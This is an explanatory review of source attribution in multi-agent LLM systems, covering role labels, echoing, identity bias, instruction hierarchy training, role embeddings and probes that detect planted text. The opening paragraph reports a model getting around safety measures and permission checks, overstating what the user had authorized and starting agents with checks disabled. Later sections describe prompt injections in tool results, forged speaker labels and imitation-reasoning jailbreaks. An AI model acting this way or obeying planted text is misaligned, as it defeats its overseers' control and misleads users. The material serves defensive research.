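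In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 getting around safety measures or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with those in which the model started other agents with permission checks turned off, made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. If the cases were spread evenly, that rate could still affect up to about 2 percent of sessions in which an agent produces 200 outputs. The figure is not a rate of source confusion, because a model can overstate a real instruction without mistaking its own words for the user's. The system card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to "hallucinate inputs", which could cover invented user messages as well as invented files.

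A company that stores both agents' conversations and what users typed could measure the rate directly by taking a random sample of sessions, finding every instruction or approval that the agent attributed to the user, and counting how many the user never sent.

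## How do several AI agents sharing one context keep their words apart?

Common chat formats have no role for a second agent. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) list the four roles in current interfaces: system, user, assistant and tool. The assistant role belongs to whichever model is about to write, so software that puts several agents into one conversation usually has to label the other agents' messages as user or tool text.

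Some systems avoid group conversations. In the coding agent OpenCode, the main agent calls a helper agent much like any other tool. The request appears as a tool call in the main agent's context and as a user message in the helper's. The helper's reply returns to the main agent as a tool result.

Agents that talk as a group need more labels. Suppose three agents are organizing a conference: Scout looks for venues, Budget checks prices, and Planner makes decisions. The table shows one way to file their messages.

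| Message | In Scout's context | In Budget's context | In Planner's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout: "The hall holds 200 people." | assistant | user, with Scout's name | user, with Scout's name |
| Budget: "It costs 3,000 euros." | user, with Budget's name | assistant | user, with Budget's name |
| Planner: "Book it." | user, with Planner's name | user, with Planner's name | assistant |

The sentence about the hall is Scout's own text in one context and supplied text in the other two. The software keeps a single record of who said what and writes a different version of it for each agent. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, express this as a rule. If speaker *s* said the words *c*, agent *i* reads

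(φᵢ(*s*), *c*)

where φᵢ(*s*) is "self" if *s* is agent *i* and "partner" otherwise. With three agents there are two partners but only one user role, so the software has to add a name.

The choice of role also affects what a message can authorize. If Planner's "Book it" is filed as user text, it has the same role as an instruction from the person paying for the conference. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, it would have no authority of its own as a tool result.

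An agent in this conversation has to know who wrote each message and keep to its own job. If the booking goes wrong, someone also has to work out whose mistake caused it. An agent can do one of these things well and still fail at another.

### Names written in ordinary text

Some interfaces accept a sender's name as a separate field. LangChain, a library for building agents, offers such a field to prevent confusion about who said what, and passes it on to model providers that support it. But Microsoft warned in its 2024 documentation for AutoGen, another such library, that models from companies other than OpenAI would not receive an agent's name unless the developer wrote it into the message. AG2, a related library, has a function that adds words such as "'Scout' said:" to the message.

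A name in ordinary text is a weaker marker than a special token because anyone can type it. If an agent named Scout writes "'Planner' said: Book it" within its own message, the tokens can be identical to those of a genuine label. A typed imitation of a special token never produces the same tokens as the real one.

The model can still use position to recognize a genuine label, which comes right after the marker that opens the message. Position no longer helps if one message contains lines from several speakers. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes an assistant for a company's chat channels, where new activity arrives as lines that each give a channel, a name, a job title and what the person wrote. A speaker could convincingly forge a colleague's message by starting a new line and typing the colleague's name and title.

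Assistants also mix up speakers when nobody is forging anything. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for one user, reports that they misidentified speakers in groups and sometimes associated one person's history with another person, for instance in shared cars and households.

### When the agents are copies of one model

Style can help an agent tell its own messages from those of a different company's model. It helps much less if Scout, Budget and Planner are copies of one model, because each copy assigns the others' sentences about the same probability as its own. Their jobs still provide some clues. A remark about prices is probably Budget's, although all three may mention prices in a real discussion.

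Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, connected two copies of a model more directly than through messages. Each copy read a card with a criterion for choosing a delivery service, for example the fastest on one card and the most reliable on the other. Xu then let one copy read its partner's key-value cache, the numbers a model stores for each token so that its attention can use them later. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays.

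The receiving copy always gave the correct surcharge, so it had received the information. But when Xu asked which priority its own card had given, the copy often named its partner's priority, which is an internalizing error. The table shows how often this happened in two small models.

| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the same positions as the receiver's own text | 49.3% | 49.1% |
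| Cache placed before the receiver's own text | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Text message without a name | 14.6% | 0% |
| Text message signed with the partner's name | 0% | 0% |

Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to its partner, so a model that ignored ownership and chose certain priorities over others would be wrong about half the time. The cached text contained the partner's name. Rewriting the card in the third person, to say that a named participant had received the priority, hardly helped.

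Placing the cache before the receiver's text greatly reduced the errors in Qwen, but it did not improve attribution in general. When Xu asked what the partner's priority was, the receiver answered correctly less often. The receiver seems to have given the partner's priority less weight overall instead of attributing it to the partner.

The signed messages show that a name in ordinary text can be enough to keep the agents' words apart when nobody imitates it. But the messages contained only a short reflection on the partner's decision and came after the receiver's card, so they don't show that text is always safer than a cache.

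### Slipping into the partner's role

An agent may start to behave like its partner even when it can identify who wrote every message. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. The paper defines echoing as an agent giving up its own role and taking on its partner's language or aims. In one conversation, an agent meant to book a hotel room proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

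In the sales conversations, echoing rates ranged from about 5 to 70 percent depending on the model. The rate was only slightly lower with reasoning (32.8 percent) than without it (37.7 percent), and echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers counted only the 93 percent of conversations that ended in a deal, so a company that checked only whether its agents completed their tasks would have missed the problem.

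GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing and agreed with human reviewers 91 percent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Telling the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue did not eliminate echoing. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply brought the echoing rate below 10 percent. But this test did not include Google's Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate, so comparing the result with the overall average would overstate the benefit.

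Luo and Laban tested whether the labels on earlier messages matter. Two agents played a client with a problem and someone responding to it. In one version, the client agent read a standard transcript with role labels. In the other, the software relabelled each line as the agent's own or its partner's, following the rule above. Human reviewers found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pair of models. They found none in the relabelled conversations, though an AI judge flagged 3 to 24 percent of those.

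Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave each agent its own version of the conversation, but still found plenty of echoing. The difference may come from the models or from the task, since a negotiating customer and seller have more reason to adopt each other's arguments than a client and an adviser do. Labelling messages from each agent's point of view seems to help, but doesn't guarantee the agent keeps its role.

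Neither study had the agents identify who wrote the earlier messages. That would show whether a customer agent that talks like the hotel agent has mistaken the hotel agent's messages for its own or is only imitating them.

### Do agents favour their own answers?

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, examined cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed. They measured how often the agent switched to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy), first with labels showing whose answer was whose and then without them. The effect of the labels is

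identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy, with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy, without labels)

A positive bias means the labels made the agent favour its peer, and a negative one means they made it favour itself. On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0 percent of the time and kept its own 19.2 percent of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent. The gap between the two rates was therefore 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without, which gives a bias of 0.584.

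The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions, and the bias favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations. Hiding the labels also made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3 percent less likely to abandon a correct medical answer for a wrong one, while reducing useful corrections by only 14.9 percent.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found the opposite bias. They also used copies of one model, but kept the labels and swapped the texts under them, so that the peer's answer appeared as the agent's own earlier answer. They then measured the agent's preference before it wrote any new reasoning:

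*m* = ln *P*(peer's answer) − ln *P*(agent's earlier answer)

Labelling the peer's text as the agent's own raised *m* by 0.75 in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 in Gemma-4-E4B. These increases multiply the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 respectively. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed *m* by at most about 0.03.

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It favoured its peer's answers on all four of Choi and colleagues' question sets, but favoured the text labelled as its own in Batra and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that removing labels changes the wording of the prompt, and a phrase announcing another agent's answer may make the model more likely to reconsider. Choi and colleagues also counted answers after the agents had written full replies. Swapping the texts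 isolates the effect of the label "yours" more cleanly, but Choi and colleagues' measure is closer to an actual debate.

Both results show that agents use the labels, so neither bias comes from a failure to read them. Hiding names can reduce the bias, but it also removes useful information. Batra and colleagues found that describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record raised *m* by 0.56 to 1.91, more than describing the peer as a professor rather than a member of the public did.

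### Which agent caused the failure?

Suppose the hall actually holds 20 people and Scout misread the number. Budget uses the wrong figure to work out the cost per guest, and Planner books the hall without checking. Readers can see from the log who wrote each message, but authorship alone does not settle who is to blame.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one, which here is Scout's. The definition also assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right. Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it would also remove the serious mistake that came later. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes.

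The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them. At best, language models correctly identified the agent responsible in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent. The models tested included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which are now well out of date.

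The low scores may also be due to how the failures were labeled. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes, and that accepting only one makes models look worse than they are. In the example, it is also reasonable to blame Planner for not checking.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, starts from successful runs instead. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset's creators inserted one error into each run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. This makes the labels more reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and real failures often involve several mistakes. *BLADE* (2026), which uses the dataset to test a method for finding errors, first removes data that would reveal the inserted error's location.

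### Summaries and shared notes

When a conversation gets too long, software often replaces the older messages with a summary. The conference agents' messages might become "The hall holds 200 people and costs 3,000 euros, so we should book it." This sentence combines a claim from Scout, a price from Budget and a decision by Planner. It has only one role marker, and a reader can't tell from "we" who decided.

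Systems differ even in which message role they give a summary. Peleg Pelc and colleagues found that OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, puts the summary in a user message. OpenCode adds a user message asking what has happened so far and puts the summary in the assistant's reply. The same sentence would therefore look like the user's statement in OpenClaw and the agent's own conclusion in OpenCode. If the user said "Don't spend more than 2,500 euros", OpenCode's method would turn that limit into assistant text, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules.

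A summary can be traced back to its sources only if the software has kept the original messages. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested ways of doing this on 685 conversations in which later replies condensed earlier ones. Methods that searched the whole conversation in one pass found 11 to 38 percent of the sources. Tracing each reply to the messages it drew on, and then tracing those messages in turn, found 82 to 94 percent.

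Recording the source of each entry in shared notes can avoid some of this loss. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), every note has fields for its owner and the notes it came from. Such records are not yet standard, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls source tracking in agents' memory "underdeveloped".

Names alone can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. If a note says that Scout, Budget and Planner all agree on the hall's size, a reader may count three sources, although the other two only repeated what Scout said. Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence in groups of three agents with the formula

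effective number of voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents in whether they answer correctly. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and it counts as one. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate reduced the number to between 1.02 and 1.07. Agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds still counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

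People who recall an event together have a similar problem, since a witness may report a detail she learned only from the other person. An interviewer who knows that the two have talked can ask each of them what she saw herself. An agent that reads only a merged summary cannot tell which details each agent observed itself and which it got from another agent, unless someone recorded this.

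## Can training or design make source attribution reliable?

People can sometimes check a memory's source against outside evidence, but they often have none. For a language model, the evidence always exists, because the software that assembles the context assigns a role to every token and can also record which tokens the model sampled. Developers can train the model to follow the role markers, change its input to make roles harder to overlook, or check the model's attributions against the software's record.

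Some decisions don't have to depend on the model. Before an agent publishes an article, the software can ask the user for approval and wait for a reply. The agent can't give that approval by writing it itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) mentions such approvals as a complement to training. But software can't interrupt the user over every sentence an agent reads, so the model still has to tell its sources apart most of the time.

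### Teaching models to rank their sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, to rank system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own output, and tool results last.

A model should follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, an assistant that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a user asks, but should ignore a request to sell a car for one dollar. To teach compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts into different roles, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked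 one were absent. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page as incompatible.

The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent for kinds of attack left out of the training data. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

A ranking only helps if the model can identify each instruction's role. Wallace and colleagues relied on special tokens to mark the roles and on software to label messages correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models trained this way give more influence to any text with a privileged label. A labelling mistake like Cursor's false interruption notice could therefore do more harm after such training.

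Wang and colleagues tested whether the training makes a model's responses depend on roles. They rebuilt the training data from the published description and used it to train a GPT-3.5 model. In their test, a system message told the model to decline certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and a user then made such a request. The researchers added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message.

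| Model | Refused when the user lifted the restriction | Refused when the system message lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Before the training, the model's response depended somewhat on who had lifted the restriction. Afterwards it hardly did, so the model seems to have learned to recognize a suspicious sentence rather than its source. The test was small, and there is no clearly correct response to a system message that contradicts itself, but a method meant to teach roles should have made the source matter more.

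Newer models still differ widely: the eight that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested followed the system message in 10 to 96 percent of conflicts with the user. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, with an average gain of 3 percentage points. Language has nothing to do with rank, so the models probably used the change as an extra sign of where one source ended and another began. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious, which refines what a model should do with a source once it has identified it.

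### One shortcut at a time

Training can have a narrow effect. Edelman and colleagues trained one of the two copies of Qwen3.5-27B described earlier on misleading content, which barely helped it with imitated markers. They trained the other on imitated markers, which did not help it with misleading content at all.

The researchers tested both copies on tasks, a wording of the question and kinds of planted text that they had kept out of training. Each copy had learned something general rather than simply memorizing its examples, but neither had learned the rule that only genuine markers count.

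The training data did not require that rule. As with the small two-layer model, reading the role word after anything that looks like a marker is enough to get every example of misleading content right. The copy trained on imitated markers may have learned that any message containing one is a tool result. That works on every imitation, but it doesn't help when a tool result sounds like a user and contains no imitated marker.

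A third copy trained on both kinds of example might well have passed both tests, but Edelman and colleagues did not train one. They accept that future models may overcome the problem this way, but worry that each new set of examples may leave another shortcut in place. This happened when Wang and colleagues added examples with the contents of the two messages swapped. Their model's resistance in one test rose from 33 to 96 percent, but the model still relied on position.

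Recent commercial models have the problem too. Edelman and colleagues gave agents simulated office work and planted extra tasks in tool results, disguised as messages from the user. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the planted tasks 63 percent as often as it did when a real user asked for them, GPT-5.4 did so 96 percent as often, and Claude Opus 5 about equally often. These tests allowed any text in the tool results. When the software neutralized quotation marks and line breaks, the figures were still 83 percent for GPT-5.4 and 84 percent for Opus 5.

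### Marking every token

In an ordinary chat format, only a few tokens in each message mark its sender's role. A model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the word "deleted" gets the same embedding whether a user or a tool sent it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the signal from the marker tokens is likely to fade in long contexts, such as when a model summarizes a novel.

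Several designs therefore change the input for every token. Suppose a system message asks for a summary, and the next message contains the text to summarize, including the word "deleted" at position 40. With an invented embedding of only two numbers, the model would receive the following:

| Design | Embedding of "deleted" | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary format | (0.2, 0.7) | 40 |
| Role vector (0.5, −0.1) added | (0.7, 0.6) | 40 |
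| Embedding rotated by a quarter turn | (−0.7, 0.2) | 40 |
| Gap of 512 after the system message | (0.2, 0.7) | 552 |
| Separate stream with its own role vector | (0.7, 0.6) | 12 in its own stream |

Wu and colleagues use the second design. They add one of four learned vectors to each token, for system text, user text, outside data or the model's output:

input = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

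They trained Llama models with and without these vectors on the same data. The vectors raised the average share of attacks that a model resisted by up to 15.75 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another, without making the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The tests used only single-turn conversations, so they did not show whether the vectors help a model keep track of a long exchange. The tests also measured the models' behavior, such as whether they output a word requested in the planted text, and not which source the models attributed the text to.

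*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data by a fixed amount and leaves those of instructions unchanged, so the same word has a different embedding depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. This separates only two roles, but an agent has to separate at least four.

*Role embeddings* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) tested added role vectors on a different problem. If a user's message contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, a model becomes more likely to behave badly itself. The relationship is roughly

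−ln *P*(bad reply) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*)

where *n* is the number of invented exchanges and *C* and *α* are constants. Suppose *C* is 10. If *α* is 0.5, going from 1 to 100 exchanges raises the probability of a bad reply from 0.00005 to 0.37. If *α* is 0.25, it reaches only 0.04. According to earlier work that Panickssery and Ackerman cite, ordinary training on such examples changes *C* but not *α*, so a longer message can make up for the training.

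Panickssery and Ackerman added one vector to every user token and another to every assistant token, then trained Llama 3 on about 2,000 examples. This lowered *α* more than the same training without the vectors. Adding the vectors again at almost every layer worked better than adding them only to the input. But the model then benefited less from additional examples when continuing a harmless sequence of numbers, which suggests that it had also become worse at learning from legitimate examples.

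Panickssery and Ackerman also say the method could fail if the vectors are introduced after most of a model's training is done. The model at first does worse with the unfamiliar vectors, and the quickest way for it to recover is to learn to subtract them, which would cancel their effect. The researchers propose using the vectors from the beginning of chat training, but their interim report doesn't test this.

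### Gaps and separate streams

Wang and colleagues changed the position numbers rather than the embeddings. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message starts at 9 + *d* instead of 9, with *d* set to 256 or 512. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same. The table gives the share of attacks that two small models resisted after training on the first version of the data, which lacks the swapped examples.

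| Test | Llama, no gap | Llama, gap | Gemma, no gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting secrets, first set | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Extracting secrets, second set | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Extracting secrets, third set | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Taking over the task | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against the third set of attempts to extract secrets, and less against attempts to take over the task. It also made models more robust when general sentences came before the main instruction. By contrast, training the marker tokens' embeddings to make them more distinctive changed no result by more than 5 points.

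These tests had one system message followed by one user message. In a conversation with dozens of turns, a gap could mark the start of a new message but not its sender. The method may also partly depend on the positional shortcut, since a gap makes it more accurate to treat low position numbers as the system's.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, replace the single sequence with a format like a table, with a column for each role and a row for each step. At each step the model reads a new token from every input column and writes one in every output column, and it can draw on all earlier rows. Each column has its own position numbers and its own learned vector. Only the software fills the user's column, so the model cannot start a user message itself, which some coding agents may have done.

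Su and colleagues trained two small models both in this format and in a single sequence, using the same data and no examples of attacks. On one test with instructions hidden in data, the format lowered the attack success rate from 76 to 42 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 81 to 42 percent in Qwen3-4B. On a test in which the user tries to get the model to reveal a secret, the attack success rate stayed above 95 percent in both models. The security tests had columns for the system, the user and the assistant but none for tools, so they don't show whether the format would stop an agent from mistaking a web page's text for its user's.

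Edelman and colleagues note that none of the studies of role vectors, gaps or streams tested imitations of special tokens. Panickssery and Ackerman's user messages contained imitation role labels, but not in the model's own format. The missing tests matter because the Qwen copy trained on misleading content could not handle imitated markers.

All these designs make the correct role easier to find, but a model could already find it by looking back to the last genuine marker. None of them prevents the model from also giving weight to style. Wang and colleagues' test, which swaps the contents of two messages, would measure how much weight the model gives to style. They suggest using their framework to assess role vectors.

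### Comparing the model with the record

A developer can also accept that the model will sometimes mistake the source of a passage and try to catch those errors. The software has a record of which passages came from a tool. If the model treats one of them as the user's, the mismatch is a warning, whatever the passage is about.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This exposed all the planted text that had fooled the model. But when the planted text also included instructions for answering such questions, detection fell to 25 percent in Qwen3.5-27B and to zero in Gemma 4 31B. Asking about every passage is also slow.

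They then trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a token was in a tool message. The training conversations had genuine markers and a realistic order of turns, but the messages consisted of tokens drawn at random. To judge a tool message, they took the highest score of any token in it:

score = max over tokens of *P*(not from a tool)

Using the maximum token score instead of the average prevents someone from hiding a short passage in a long page. If 20 of 2,000 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, the average is about 0.02, but the maximum is 0.9.

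The probes caught more than 99 percent of the planted text that had fooled a model at least once in eight runs, and they raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 700 conversations. The probes also caught the text that direct questioning had missed.

Random tokens probably worked so well because the probe could learn only how the conversation's structure affects the activations. A probe trained on real conversations could also learn that tool results look like data and user messages sound like requests, and would then make the same mistakes as the model. Ye and colleagues had found that a role's typical style shifts the activations in much the same direction as its marker. A probe that has never seen a user's style can therefore still react when that style misleads the model.

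Edelman and colleagues also built more than 100 probes for each model using Ye and colleagues' method, which uses neutral web text in single messages. Even the best of these did worse than Edelman and colleagues' own probes, and they attribute the difference to their use of whole conversations. Probes trained on examples of attacks also did worse, presumably because they had learned to recognize particular attacks.

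Mogford's doubts about whether a role probe reads the cause of a model's behaviour matter less for a detector, which only has to react reliably when the model is fooled. A direction that works well for detection can still work poorly for control. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the direction that best separated replies following the system from replies following the user, the share that followed the system rose only from 13 to 16 percent. Shifting them along a different direction, the average of four separate probes, raised it to 53 percent.

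The detector misses several kinds of error:

- A model may know that an instruction came from a web page and follow it anyway, because it seems reasonable. There is then no mismatch to find.
- If the software assigns the wrong role, the record itself is wrong.
- The probes grouped user and assistant text together as "not from a tool". They could not have caught an agent that took its own "Please deploy" for the user's words. That would need a probe that separates those two roles, which Edelman and colleagues did not test.

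The method also requires access to the model's activations. A company running its own model has this access, but a customer using the model over the internet usually does not.

### When a model distrusts its own reasoning

Ye and colleagues report that in late 2025, adding imitation reasoning to harmful requests raised the rate at which models complied from almost zero to about 60 percent. The attack depended so heavily on style that replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered its success rate by 19 percent. Most of the leading closed models now resist it. Ye and colleagues suspect that these models discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models are still relying on style rather than on the text's location in a user's message, which Ye and colleagues consider a safety problem in its own right.

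A model that recognizes its own reasoning by style can reduce one kind of error only by increasing another. Suppose genuine reasoning sounds more like the model than imitations do, but the two overlap, with a *d*′ of 1. A criterion halfway between them accepts 31 percent of imitations and rejects 31 percent of genuine reasoning. A criterion strict enough to accept only 5 percent of imitations rejects 74 percent of genuine reasoning. Good imitations make the trade-off worse. The ones Ye and colleagues tested scored higher on their reasoning probe than the model's real reasoning did. The role marker avoids this trade-off because it separates the two perfectly.

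If a model discards a correct step of its own reasoning because of an unusual phrase, it has to repeat the work or answer without it. The experiments on the self-correction blind spot showed that models need to check their own text more, but they should check the content for mistakes. An odd tone is poor evidence of a mistake, and checking for it would miss a false step written in the model's usual style.

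Ye and colleagues offer this as an impression of recent models and give no measurements, so we don't know how large the drawback is. To measure it, someone could reword a model's correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style, leave it under the genuine reasoning marker, and count how often the model abandons the conclusion.
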